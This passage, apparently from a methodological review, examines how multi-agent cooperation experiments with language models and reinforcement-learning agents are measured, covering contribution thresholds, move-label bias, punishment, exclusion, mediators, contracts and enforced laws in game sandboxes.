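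The paper compares two different measures when it concludes that larger groups create bottlenecks. It reports that o3-mini's "pipeline efficiency" fell from 95% to 47% when the group doubled to 20 agents. The 95% is the share of completed tasks that agents submitted, while the 47% is the group's 187 finished tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for 20 agents. The 20-agent figures for all eight models are calculated this second way. Measured as a share of the maximum at both group sizes, o3-mini's output fell only from 51% to 47% and o3's rose from 17% to 18%, though DeepSeek-R1's did fall sharply, from 42% to 20%.

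### How much giving counts as cooperation

When agents can choose an amount, the researcher has to decide how much counts as cooperation. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, Claude contributed an average of 10 of its 20 tokens in the silent condition. It scored 100% only because any contribution above zero counted. A threshold of half the tokens, or all of them, would also have been reasonable.

Claude's average alone is consistent with a wide range of scores. If Claude always gave a whole number of tokens and never gave zero, it gave at least 10 in anywhere from 9% to 100% of its decisions, and all 20 in anywhere from none to 47%. But the other models' averages suggest that Claude gave exactly 10 each time. In the silent runs of the messaging experiment, the averages for DeepSeek and GPT-4o match what they would be if every contribution they made were exactly 10 tokens, and those for Gemini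 and Grok also fit, allowing for rounding. If Claude did the same, its scores are as follows.

| Minimum contribution that counts | Claude in silence | Claude with public messages |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 10 | 100% | 100% |
| All 20 | 0% | 100% |

Public messages doubled Claude's contributions, but the study's measure showed no effect because it recorded only whether contributions reached 10 tokens. Raising that threshold to 11 would lower the score without messages from 100% to 0%. Researchers should therefore choose any threshold before seeing the results, and report the average contribution and the full distribution alongside it.

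The number 10 may also come from the action space. It is the midpoint of the range from 0 to 20, and a model unsure how generous to be might pick the middle of whatever range it is given. If the only options were 0 and 20, the same model would have to choose between full generosity and free riding. Similarly, List noticed that when players in a dictator game can give or take up to $5, the midpoint is to do neither.

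### From text to moves

The harness has to convert a model's text into a move. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) made this conversion very strict in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to play repeated games, and let each agent produce only one token per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, "C" meant cooperate, "D" meant defect, and any other token was illegal. An agent that made an illegal move got −1, one point less than the game's lowest payoff, and the round was removed from both players' histories.

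Garcia Segura and colleagues also left illegal moves out of the results. These made up only about 2% of actions in the prisoner's dilemma, too few to matter much. With a model that makes more illegal moves, excluding them could change the result considerably. Suppose 40 of 100 moves are cooperative, 40 are defections and 20 are illegal. The cooperation rate is 50% if the researcher drops the illegal moves, 40% if they count as defections and 60% if they count as cooperation. Replacing illegal moves with a default move in the harness also determines how they are counted, but less visibly.

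Formatting rules can also make a willing agent look unhelpful. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a submission must begin with "Combined result of:" and list every piece. An agent that has collected all four pieces but gets the wording wrong earns nothing for the group.

The labels on the moves matter too. Before training, Garcia Segura and colleagues measured how likely Gemma was to cooperate when different letters stood for the two moves and the payoffs stayed the same.

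| Letters for cooperate and defect | First round | After both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| H and K | 60% | 89% |
| N and Y | 68% | 38% |
| I and X | 12% | 21% |

The researchers chose these pairs from 325 to get opponents with very different starting tendencies, so the table shows how much labels can change a small model's behavior, not how much they usually do. The order of the moves in the prompt also mattered. When they kept C and D but reversed their order, both agents cooperated in 99% of rounds at the start of training.

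Larger models have similar biases. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games with two moves, A and B. They used each model's internal activations to estimate what it expected its opponent to do, then worked out the best reply. When the best reply was A, the models often chose it with a probability above 90%. When it was B, they chose it with a much lower probability, which varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the models favored the letter A itself, not whichever move came first.

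In a sandbox that calls cooperation A and defection B, a model's preference for the letter A would look like a preference for cooperating. A model may also prefer one of two neutral letters, such as Affonso's J and F. Researchers can check for this by swapping the labels in half the games and reporting the two halves separately. If the cooperation rates differ, the labels are affecting the score.

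### Adding a harmful move

*The Energy Society* includes one of the few experiments with language models that add a harmful move and keep everything else the same. Five agents, running on models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, spend energy on every token they generate and shut down when they run out. Each day, an agent can try to answer an exam question for a reward of 200, 500 or 800 energy, donate energy to another agent, or do nothing. In one variant, it can also spend 10 energy to sabotage one of the day's 12 questions, so that nobody earns anything from that question.

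The researchers ran this variant five times with agents told to maximize their own energy and five times with agents told to maximize the group's. Only one agent, Qwen3-8B, used sabotage. It did so four times (8% of its actions), all under the selfish instruction.

Avoiding sabotage is not evidence of restraint here, because a completely selfish agent would avoid it too. Sabotage takes up the agent's turn, so the agent gives up the chance to earn at least 200 energy, and it gains nothing when a rival loses. The rival may not even have chosen the sabotaged question. A harmful move tests restraint only if the agent can profit from it, as in List's experiment, where every dollar taken went to the taker.

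The agents also hindered each other in subtler ways than sabotage. Before acting, each one recommends a question to every agent, and those that answer the same question correctly split the reward. Agents with the selfish instruction more often recommended the same question to several rivals while leaving it out of their own plans. Some of this may have been poor planning, but a researcher who counted only sabotage would have missed it.

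An unused move might still affect behavior, as the option to take did for some of List's dictators. Under the group instruction, nobody used sabotage, yet hard questions made up 48% of attempts when sabotage was available and 36% when it wasn't. With only five runs of each version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A better test would adapt List's design to the public goods game. The pot would start with 100 tokens, and each of five agents would hold 20. As before, the experimenter would multiply the final pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. In one version agents could only add tokens, while in the other they could also withdraw up to 20 each. Each agent would end with 64 tokens if all of them added 20, 52 if nobody touched the pot, and 40 if all of them withdrew 20. Withdrawing a token gains the taker 0.68 tokens and loses each of the others 0.32. A selfish agent gains as much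 from taking a token as from keeping one it could have contributed, so the two versions allow different kinds of defection with the same gain per token.

The test would also need a third version with an extra move that harms nobody, such as placing tokens in a private account that returns them unchanged, because adding any move can affect play, whatever the move does. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini came close to making the best use of its beliefs in games with two moves but fell short again in games with three.

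If a model contributes as much when it can withdraw as when it can't, its generosity doesn't depend on withdrawal being impossible. If it stops contributing but doesn't withdraw anything, it was probably contributing earlier to avoid the most selfish option available, as List thinks many dictators were. If it empties the pot, it was already willing to take in the first game but had no way to show it.

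Testing the effect of lies would be even simpler. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the software already has the true value of every piece, so it could fill in that value whenever an agent sends a piece. Comparing runs with and without this safeguard would show how much revenue the group loses to false information.

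## Whether agents can punish or exclude each other

A fine harms its target but can help the group if it makes defection unprofitable. If each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, the others must spend about 4.5 tokens (13.6 ÷ 3) to cancel the 13.6 tokens that a free rider gains in the five-agent public goods game, or five if they can spend only whole tokens.

Suppose four agents contribute everything and one of them pays the full five tokens to fine the free rider. The free rider ends the round with 30.6 tokens instead of 45.6, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. If it contributes in the next round, each of the other four agents receives an extra 6.4 tokens. This more than repays the punisher's five tokens, but the other three gain the same amount without having paid anything. Every contributor would therefore prefer someone else to pay, and if they all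 wait, nobody fines the free rider. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

When agents know which round is the last, a selfish agent has no reason to pay to fine others in any round. In the last round, there are no later contributions for a fine to increase. Everyone will then defect in that round whatever happened before, so a fine in the second-to-last round is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Standard theory therefore predicted neither fines nor contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but people made both.

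Fines also cost the group, because the punisher's five tokens and the target's 15 both disappear. A full contribution adds only 12 tokens to the group's total, so the group comes out ahead only if the fine gets the free rider to contribute fully for at least two rounds. A convincing threat is much cheaper because nobody has to carry it out. Low spending on fines can therefore mean either that the threat is working or that agents are ignoring the option.

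Designers vary widely in how many points they make an agent lose to punish another, relative to the target's loss. In the apple-harvesting game of *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), the punisher loses one point and the target loses 50. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the punisher loses 20 and the target loses 35. But in that game, an agent that punishes another marked for eating a forbidden berry also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Agents can therefore learn to punish these violations without any concern for the group, because the reward solves the second-order problem of why an agent would accept a loss to punish others.

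### One tagger among twelve

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to collect apples on a grid in episodes of 1,000 steps. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain nearby, and never where none remain. Agents can also exclude each other by firing a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the removed agent can't harvest while it is out, and the agent that fires spends time aiming.

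Early in training, the agents moved more or less at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the field. At its lowest, their harvest was less than half what it had been at the start. From about episode 1,500 they learned to tag one another, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. In a similar experiment without the tagging beam, agents kept exhausting the field.

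The agents tagged rivals to get the apples for themselves, not to punish greed. They did this first when apples were scarce and later when there were plenty. The field recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time.

Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more apples than they did. The other eleven exhausted most of the remaining map. The agents had no way to bargain, and none accepted a limit in return for others doing the same. The agent with the beam spared some apples because, with the others excluded, it would get to eat whatever grew back, just as an agent alone on a map would.

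Judged by the stock alone, this would look like successful cooperation. Perolat and colleagues also measured equality and "peace", the time agents spend untagged, and found that peace fell while sustainability rose. Inequality was greater on maps where walls made territory easier to defend. By their estimate, an agent late in training always did better by tagging, although the average harvest was highest when seven of the twelve did not tag. Leibo and colleagues had treated using a similar beam in Gathering as aggression, so the same move can count against cooperation in one study and raise a cooperation score in another.

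The incentive to exclude others also depends on the game. In GovSim's fishery, selfish agents have a reason to exclude anyone. Five fishers can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake, but if they shut one out, the other four can take 12.5 each, however restrained the fifth had been. In the public goods game, selfish agents have a reason to exclude only free riders. Shutting out a lone free rider raises each contributor's payoff from 25.6 tokens to 32, but shutting out a fellow contributor leaves it at 32.

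### Punishment and robbery in Melting Pot

Many later experiments with learning agents use Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the expanded version, which has more than 50 games. In several of them, agents can "zap" each other with a beam.

| Game | What agents do | Effect of a zap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Clean a river so that apples grow, or eat the apples | Removes the target for 50 steps |
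| Allelopathic Harvest | Plant berries, which ripen faster if most are one color, or eat them | Freezes the target for 25 steps; a second zap soon afterwards removes it for 25 steps and costs it 10 points |
| Territory | Claim resources that pay their owner | Removes the target for good |

In Territory, an agent that zaps a rival permanently removes a competitor, whether or not the rival has done anything wrong. Permanent removal dates from the original Melting Pot collection, as *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) explains.

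Agents can use the beam both to punish others and to rob them. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this for Allelopathic Harvest, and *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) makes the same point about that game and a version of Clean Up. An agent that zaps a free rider next to a ripe berry punishes the free rider and also gets the berry. The number of zaps therefore doesn't measure how well agents enforce a norm.

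Researchers could instead check whether agents zap free riders more often than they zap agents who have just cleaned or planted, at the same distance from food. In the two games of the public-sanctions paper, agents could learn to target free riders because an agent's color shows what work it has done recently. A stricter test would make the food near a zapped agent unavailable until that agent returns, so the shooter gains nothing by removing it.

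Being able to zap each other with a beam may even hinder coordination among agents. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied 24 agents who all benefit if they plant the same color of berry but prefer different colors. The agents settled on a common color more thoroughly when the researchers disabled zapping.

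The effect of punishment depends heavily on which moves are punished. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* that adding a punishment move to standard learning algorithms often fails to produce cooperation. Their agents learn to predict which of another agent's moves would hurt them most, and a formula penalizes those moves. They tested this in a game where two agents collect coins, and each loses two points when the other takes a coin of its color. The pair earned 24.6 points in total with a trained predictor and 0.01 with an untrained one, which had no sound basis for choosing what to punish.

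### Language models that fine each other

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft from June, tested language models in a game where punishment works well among people. Four copies of a model play for ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. In the version with punishment, agents see what the others gave and can assign each of them up to ten points. Each point takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, who doesn't learn who assigned it.

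The models are six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The table gives average contributions in the last round. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means agents punished generosity.

| Parameters | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Punishment per extra token given |
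|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Among people, the option to punish raised last-round contributions by 12.2 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. None of the six models could have matched that increase, because they all still gave at least eight of a maximum 20 tokens without punishment. They could have given somewhat more with the option to punish, but contributions fell at every size.

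Contributions may have fallen partly because agents punished the wrong targets. A contributor in this game already loses 0.6 tokens on each token it gives, and the punishment that the 1.5-billion model's agents received for generosity at least doubled that loss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the largest fall occurred with the 3-billion model, which punished high and low contributors about equally. Contributions also fell slightly with the 32-billion model, which mostly punished low contributors.

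People sometimes punish contributors in revenge for earlier fines. Teo found almost no relation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, and argues that the models single out generous players from the start. This fits the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the whole game. Teo regards the findings about who gets punished as tentative because they change with model size and prompt wording.

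Teo's other caveat is that the software records zero punishment when it can't find a number in a model's free-text answer, so the recorded amounts are a lower bound. Teo expects this to have little effect on the last column of the table, but that depends on whether parsing fails equally often for punishments of high and low contributors. A failure also changes the game itself, since an agent that should have paid a fine keeps its tokens.

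To test whether the word "punishment" itself reduced cooperation, Teo tried the same sanction under four names with four of the model sizes. No name consistently raised or lowered contributions, and Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction is what reduces cooperation. Yet the name made a large difference for individual models. The 14-billion model ended at 10.7 tokens with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points", a gap more than twice the drop shown for that model in the table. The 7-billion model contributed 16.0 tokens when the sanction was called a "fee", slightly more than it did without any sanction. The size of the effect on any one model is therefore uncertain, but its direction is more reliable, since contributions were lower than without punishment in 15 of the 16 combinations of size and name.

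*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found larger falls in almost the same game. Nine of the twelve downloadable models it covers allow a comparison of last-round contributions with and without punishment. In four of the nine, contributions were lower with punishment, by as much as 53% of the endowment, or 10.6 tokens. The models that spent most on punishment also had the largest falls. Fines may have discouraged contributions, but agents may also have fined each other more because contributions were low.

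Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change when punishment was available. Without punishment, every Qwen3 8B agent had given all its tokens and every Qwen3 14B agent had given exactly half, so no agent gave less than the others in its group. Most of the models had little free riding for punishment to correct. Eight of the eleven with complete results gave at least 78% of their tokens in the last round without punishment, compared with about 15% for people. A fairer comparison with people would use models whose contributions collapse when they can't punish, as Qwen3 32B's did.

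### Simulations in which punishment worked

In two 2025 studies that seem to show punishment sustaining cooperation, fixed rules or assigned roles produced much of the effect.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated fishery in which agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. When the researchers switched punishment off at step 15, cooperation collapsed and the stock ran out sooner. The agents in this test were simple programs that each inspected a random neighbor with some probability and, if the neighbor had caught more than the group's limit, punished it with another set probability.

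The researchers then replaced the programs with language models, which decided for themselves whom to punish. They removed the agents' ability to learn from successful peers, their vote on a shared norm, or both. Groups with neither peer learning nor a vote lasted 16 steps on average, while groups that started out selfish and had a vote but no peer learning lasted 38. The vote may well have helped, but the effect of punishment is unclear because the researchers never removed it.

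*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Llama 3 70B throughout. Eight agents in two groups of four played the Diner's Dilemma for ten rounds. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies.

- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes defectors.
- An easygoing cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
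- A reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, then cooperates for good.
- A moralist cooperates and punishes defectors, agents who fail to punish them, and agents who let those non-punishers off.

After each round, an agent compared its score with that of another agent chosen at random and adopted that agent's strategy with a probability set by a formula (95% if the other agent was three points ahead). When the prompt didn't specify the losses from punishment, reluctant cooperators took over with either starting mix. When the target of a fine lost three or six times as much as the punisher, cooperators who punish took over instead in all four runs.

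The model carried out its assigned strategies almost without error, so the experiment shows that it can follow instructions to punish, but not that it would choose to. The strategies also guarantee that punishment works, because they require a reluctant cooperator to reform after a single fine. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran each of the six conditions once and call the results preliminary.

The moralists illustrate one solution to the second-order problem. In the five-agent game, an agent saves five tokens by refusing to pay for a fine but loses six if others spend two tokens punishing the refusal. Such punishment enforces bad rules just as well as good ones. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose 1992 model supplied the strategies, said in their title that punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else".

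Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents decide whom to punish. The agents also chose whether to play under rules that allowed sanctions, so the results don't isolate the effect of punishment.

### Peers and a central enforcer

In all these games agents punish as peers. Each agent decides whom to fine and gives up some of its own payoff to do it, so several may fine the same free rider, or all may leave it to somebody else. The alternative is a central enforcer, a single agent or program that fines the rest. It doesn't have to predict whether others will punish, and it can apply the same standard to everyone, but the group then depends on one agent's judgment, honesty and information.

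The manager in Seyedin and colleagues' Hierarchical Game is an enforcer of this kind. It gains 6.4 tokens a round from each free rider that starts contributing, at a one-time cost of five. A peer would face the same costs and gains, but the manager can't rely on anyone else to impose the fine. Even a selfish manager should therefore fine free riders, unless it is the last round or it expects that they still won't contribute. The manager can spend at most ten tokens a round on fines, which is enough to cancel the gains of two full free riders but not of three.

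None of these studies compares punishment by peers with punishment by a central enforcer while keeping the models, total budget and messages the same. Such a comparison should also include an automatic enforcer, a program that fines agents 15 tokens if they contribute less than the full 20. Contributing everything would then be the best move whatever the others did. If a model still gave little, it would be failing to respond to the incentive. If it contributed under automatic fines but not under peer fines, the problem would lie in how the agents punish. Researchers could check that by placing the model among scripted contributors and one scripted free rider and recording whom it fines.

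### When a missing punishment move matters

If agents fail to cooperate in an experiment without punishment, that doesn't show they are unable to cooperate. Many groups of people would fail the same test, as Fehr and Gächter's players did when they couldn't punish each other.

The lack of any option to punish or exclude others is a serious objection to a sandbox when a few agents in a repeated group game free ride on willing contributors, who have no other way to respond to the free riders alone. The objection is weaker in a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma, where players can already punish each other by defecting. It is weak when agents empty a lake because they miscalculated how much fishing it could sustain. It does not apply to selfish agents who meet only once, because they would never pay to fine each other.

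Even where the objection holds, it shows only that the claim is unproven, not that it is false. Punishment lowered contributions at every size Teo tested and in four of Bin Tareaf's nine comparisons, so adding it to a failed experiment with a similar model could easily make the outcome worse. Showing that punishment would have saved a group requires testing the same model with the option added, in a game where agents can see who defected.

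Researchers could start with Seyedin and colleagues' mixed group without Grok or a manager, where Qwen Plus was the only habitual free rider. They could show all five agents everyone's contributions and let each agent pay one token to fine another three, then compare this with a version that shows the contributions but doesn't allow fines. If Qwen then contributed and the group earned more even after paying for the fines, the original group had lacked only a way to enforce cooperation. If the contributors refused to pay for fines, or fined one another, the inability to fine would not have been what limited cooperation in the original group.

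## Negotiation phases, delegation and binding contracts

A fine takes points from an agent after it defects. Agents can also agree on a plan, sign a contract or delegate the decision to a third party before anyone moves. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) counts delegation and contracts among commitment devices, which tie an agent to a later action it might otherwise have reason to avoid.

A sandbox with such a device usually adds a stage in which agents propose terms, a vote that picks one proposal, and software that enforces the result. Only the enforcement changes what an agent earns by defecting. If agents can vote for a plan and then ignore it, the vote is cheap talk, and standard theory predicts that selfish players in a one-shot dilemma will defect anyway.

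### A contract and a mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2 points. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Column does, so cooperating is the dominant move. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect, because a player gains 1 point by defecting without the contract. The contract also leaves the pair's total unchanged, since it moves points from one player to the other, whereas a fine reduces the total.

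The contract applies only if both players sign. Signing therefore carries no risk, but a player who expects the other to refuse also gains nothing by signing, so it is still an equilibrium for both to refuse and defect.

A mediator is a third party, here a simple program, that moves for any player who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Row's points are then as follows.

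| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Row cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns Row less than defecting, and it earns more if Column also delegates. But the two earn the same if Column defects, so the incentive is weaker than under a signed contract. If the mediator cooperated on behalf of a lone delegator, delegating would have the same result as cooperating, and that player would get 0 against a defector.

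*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents vote on what the mediator should do when only one trader delegates. Canceling the trade protects that trader, but the prompt includes a warning that canceling may discourage agents from using the mediator.

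### Six models under the same four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues presented CoopEval at ICML 2026. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, a traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game in which both players choose at the same time. The researchers prompted every agent to maximize its own points. With three repeats for each combination of players, game and rules, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

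The researchers compared the plain games with versions that added one of four mechanisms.

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see their last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and see each partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Each agent proposes a mediator and votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and each agent then delegates or plays for itself.
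- **Contracts:** Each agent proposes a payment to or from the other players for every possible move. The agents vote in the same way, and the winning contract takes effect only if all of them sign.

A CoopEval contract that gives a player 1 point for cooperating and takes 1 for defecting is the same as the example above. The transfers cancel if both players make the same move, and otherwise the defector gives the cooperator 2 points in total.

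The table gives average earnings, scaled so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
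| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these averages equal the share of cooperative moves, because each such move adds the same amount to the group's total and contract payments cancel out. In the trust game, they measure only how often the investor trusts the other player, because the trustee's decision to share or keep the money doesn't change the total.

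Contracts have the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, which these averages leave out, and contracts helped less in it than any other mechanism. They raised average earnings from 3.67 to 4.33 points out of 5, while the other mechanisms raised them to at least 4.7. GPT-4o and Qwen still earned only about 3.5 points each with contracts, and the researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

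### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can turn an outcome that everyone prefers to an existing equilibrium into a subgame perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the theorem requires a high enough chance of further rounds. For reputation, it also requires the fuller records.

The proof uses the same idea each time. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone departs from the plan, everyone returns to the old equilibrium.

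1. Under repetition, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. If the game continues with probability δ, a player can expect δ ÷ (1 − δ) later rounds, or four when δ is 0.8. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if δ is at least one half.
2. Under reputation, a player who defects against someone in good standing loses their own good standing, and others then defect against them. Defecting against a player in bad standing is allowed. To tell these cases apart, players need to know the records of their partner's earlier partners.
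3. Under mediation, everyone proposes a mediator that plays the better outcome if all delegate and the old equilibrium otherwise. They vote only for that mediator and delegate only to it.
4. With contracts, everyone proposes that each player who does their part should collect a payment from each of the others, large enough to outweigh any gain from defecting. If all do their part, the payments cancel.

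Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, and agents who each expect it will stay there.

The mechanisms differ in how much agents must work out about one another. Once everyone has signed a good contract, cooperating is an agent's best choice whatever it expects the others to do. Under repetition, an agent has reason to cooperate only if it believes its partner will reciprocate. Under reputation, it must interpret its partner's history and guess how strangers will interpret its own. Tewolde calls this difference strategic legibility and offers it as one possible explanation of the ranking.

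The models' reasoning fits that explanation. Under reputation, they expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases, far more often than under the other mechanisms. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. The fuller records, which the theorem requires, led to less cooperation than the simpler ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, shortening the fuller records from three rounds to two raised cooperation from 36% to 54%. But lengthening them to four also raised it slightly, to 41%, so some of the variation may be noise.

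Another difference in the comparison is that agents could propose a plan and vote on it before playing under mediation and contracts, but not under repetition and reputation. Tewolde acknowledges that voting may have helped mediation and contracts succeed, and that reputation may have suffered because agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging records.

The vote made good proposals easier to use, since one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the others did. Agents then signed the winning contract at high rates, but GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate to the winning mediator.

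### What happens when the best earners multiply

Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard calculation from evolutionary biology and game theory, to estimate what happens when users keep switching to the models that earn the most. They started with equal shares of all six models. At each step, they calculated what each model would earn on average against the current mix, multiplied its share by e^(0.1 × earnings), and rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. They repeated this step 1,000 times.

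Suppose a share p of a population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates until betrayed, and the rest always defect. The cooperators earn on average 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p points per game, and the defectors earn 7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p, so the cooperators earn more whenever p is above 25%. If they start as half of the population, they earn 1.4 points a round against the defectors' 1.2, and one step raises their share from 50% to 50.5%. These small gains add up over 1,000 steps. Without repetition, a defector earns 1 point more than a cooperator in any mix, so the cooperators die out.

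CoopEval's results followed this pattern. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that had sometimes cooperated. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 with mediation and from 0.80 to 1.00 with contracts. The researchers could not calculate this for reputation, because players change partners every round.

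The final scores come from a calculation that gave more weight to models that earned well against one another and less to those that did badly. No model changed its behavior and the agents played no new games, so the scores do not mean that all six models learned to cooperate. In one example with contracts in the public goods game, Qwen earned second most in the equal mix but second least in the final one. The outcome can also depend on the starting mix. In the simple example above, defectors take over if fewer than 25% of agents start out as conditional cooperators.

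### Agreements without enforcement

CoopEval doesn't test voting and contract enforcement separately, so it can't show how much each contributes. The closest test of enforcement alone is *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026), which trained four identical agents, representing countries, to decide each year how much to cut emissions. Before acting, each agent proposed deals to the others and accepted or rejected theirs. The researchers kept this negotiation stage the same and changed only the penalty for falling short of an accepted deal.

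| Penalty | Group reward | Highest average commitment accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | not reported |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 0.32 |

The rewards are negative because they count the costs of climate damage and policy, and each range covers three training runs. If every country had made the same fixed effort, the reward would have been −87.1. Agents with low or medium penalties did better than that, while agents with non-binding deals did worse. High penalties made agents avoid ambitious commitments. Agents that learn by trial and error sometimes break deals by accident, which may have taught them to promise less, even though in theory a large penalty should not deter an agent that intends to comply.

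These results support enforcement as the cause, at least for such agents. The experiment had no version without negotiation, so it doesn't show whether non-binding deals were better than no deals.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added law-making to GovSim's fishery. Five language-model agents could discuss their catches in both versions, and in one they could also write laws as short programs, which the software enforced after a majority vote. Each agent needed seven units of fish a month to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with law-making lasted 12 months without anyone starving (30 of 40 runs), compared with 52.5% of groups without it (21 of 40). The p-value was 0.035, but 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons, so the evidence is weak. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of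 the vote from that of the enforcement.

When the lake could not feed everyone, law-making made almost no difference, partly because agents had to vote on laws. They often proposed laws to expel someone but passed only 3.4% of them. When a single agent could enact laws alone, all expulsion laws passed and success rose from 2.5% to 15%, though this too could be chance. Success here means only that nobody starved, so a group that expelled members could still count as successful.

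The information on the ballot also affected votes. Rehm varied when one law would expel a member. Agents approved the law 8% of the time when the expulsion would be immediate and the preview named the member, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effect. A voting stage therefore adds design choices to the sandbox, even when the available laws stay the same.

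Gupta and colleagues came closer to testing a vote without enforcement. Their language-model agents each proposed a norm in ordinary words and then voted. The software sent everyone the winning text but left the agents to judge compliance. Groups with a vote survived longer, but the agents could also punish one another, so this result may have depended on the threat of punishment.

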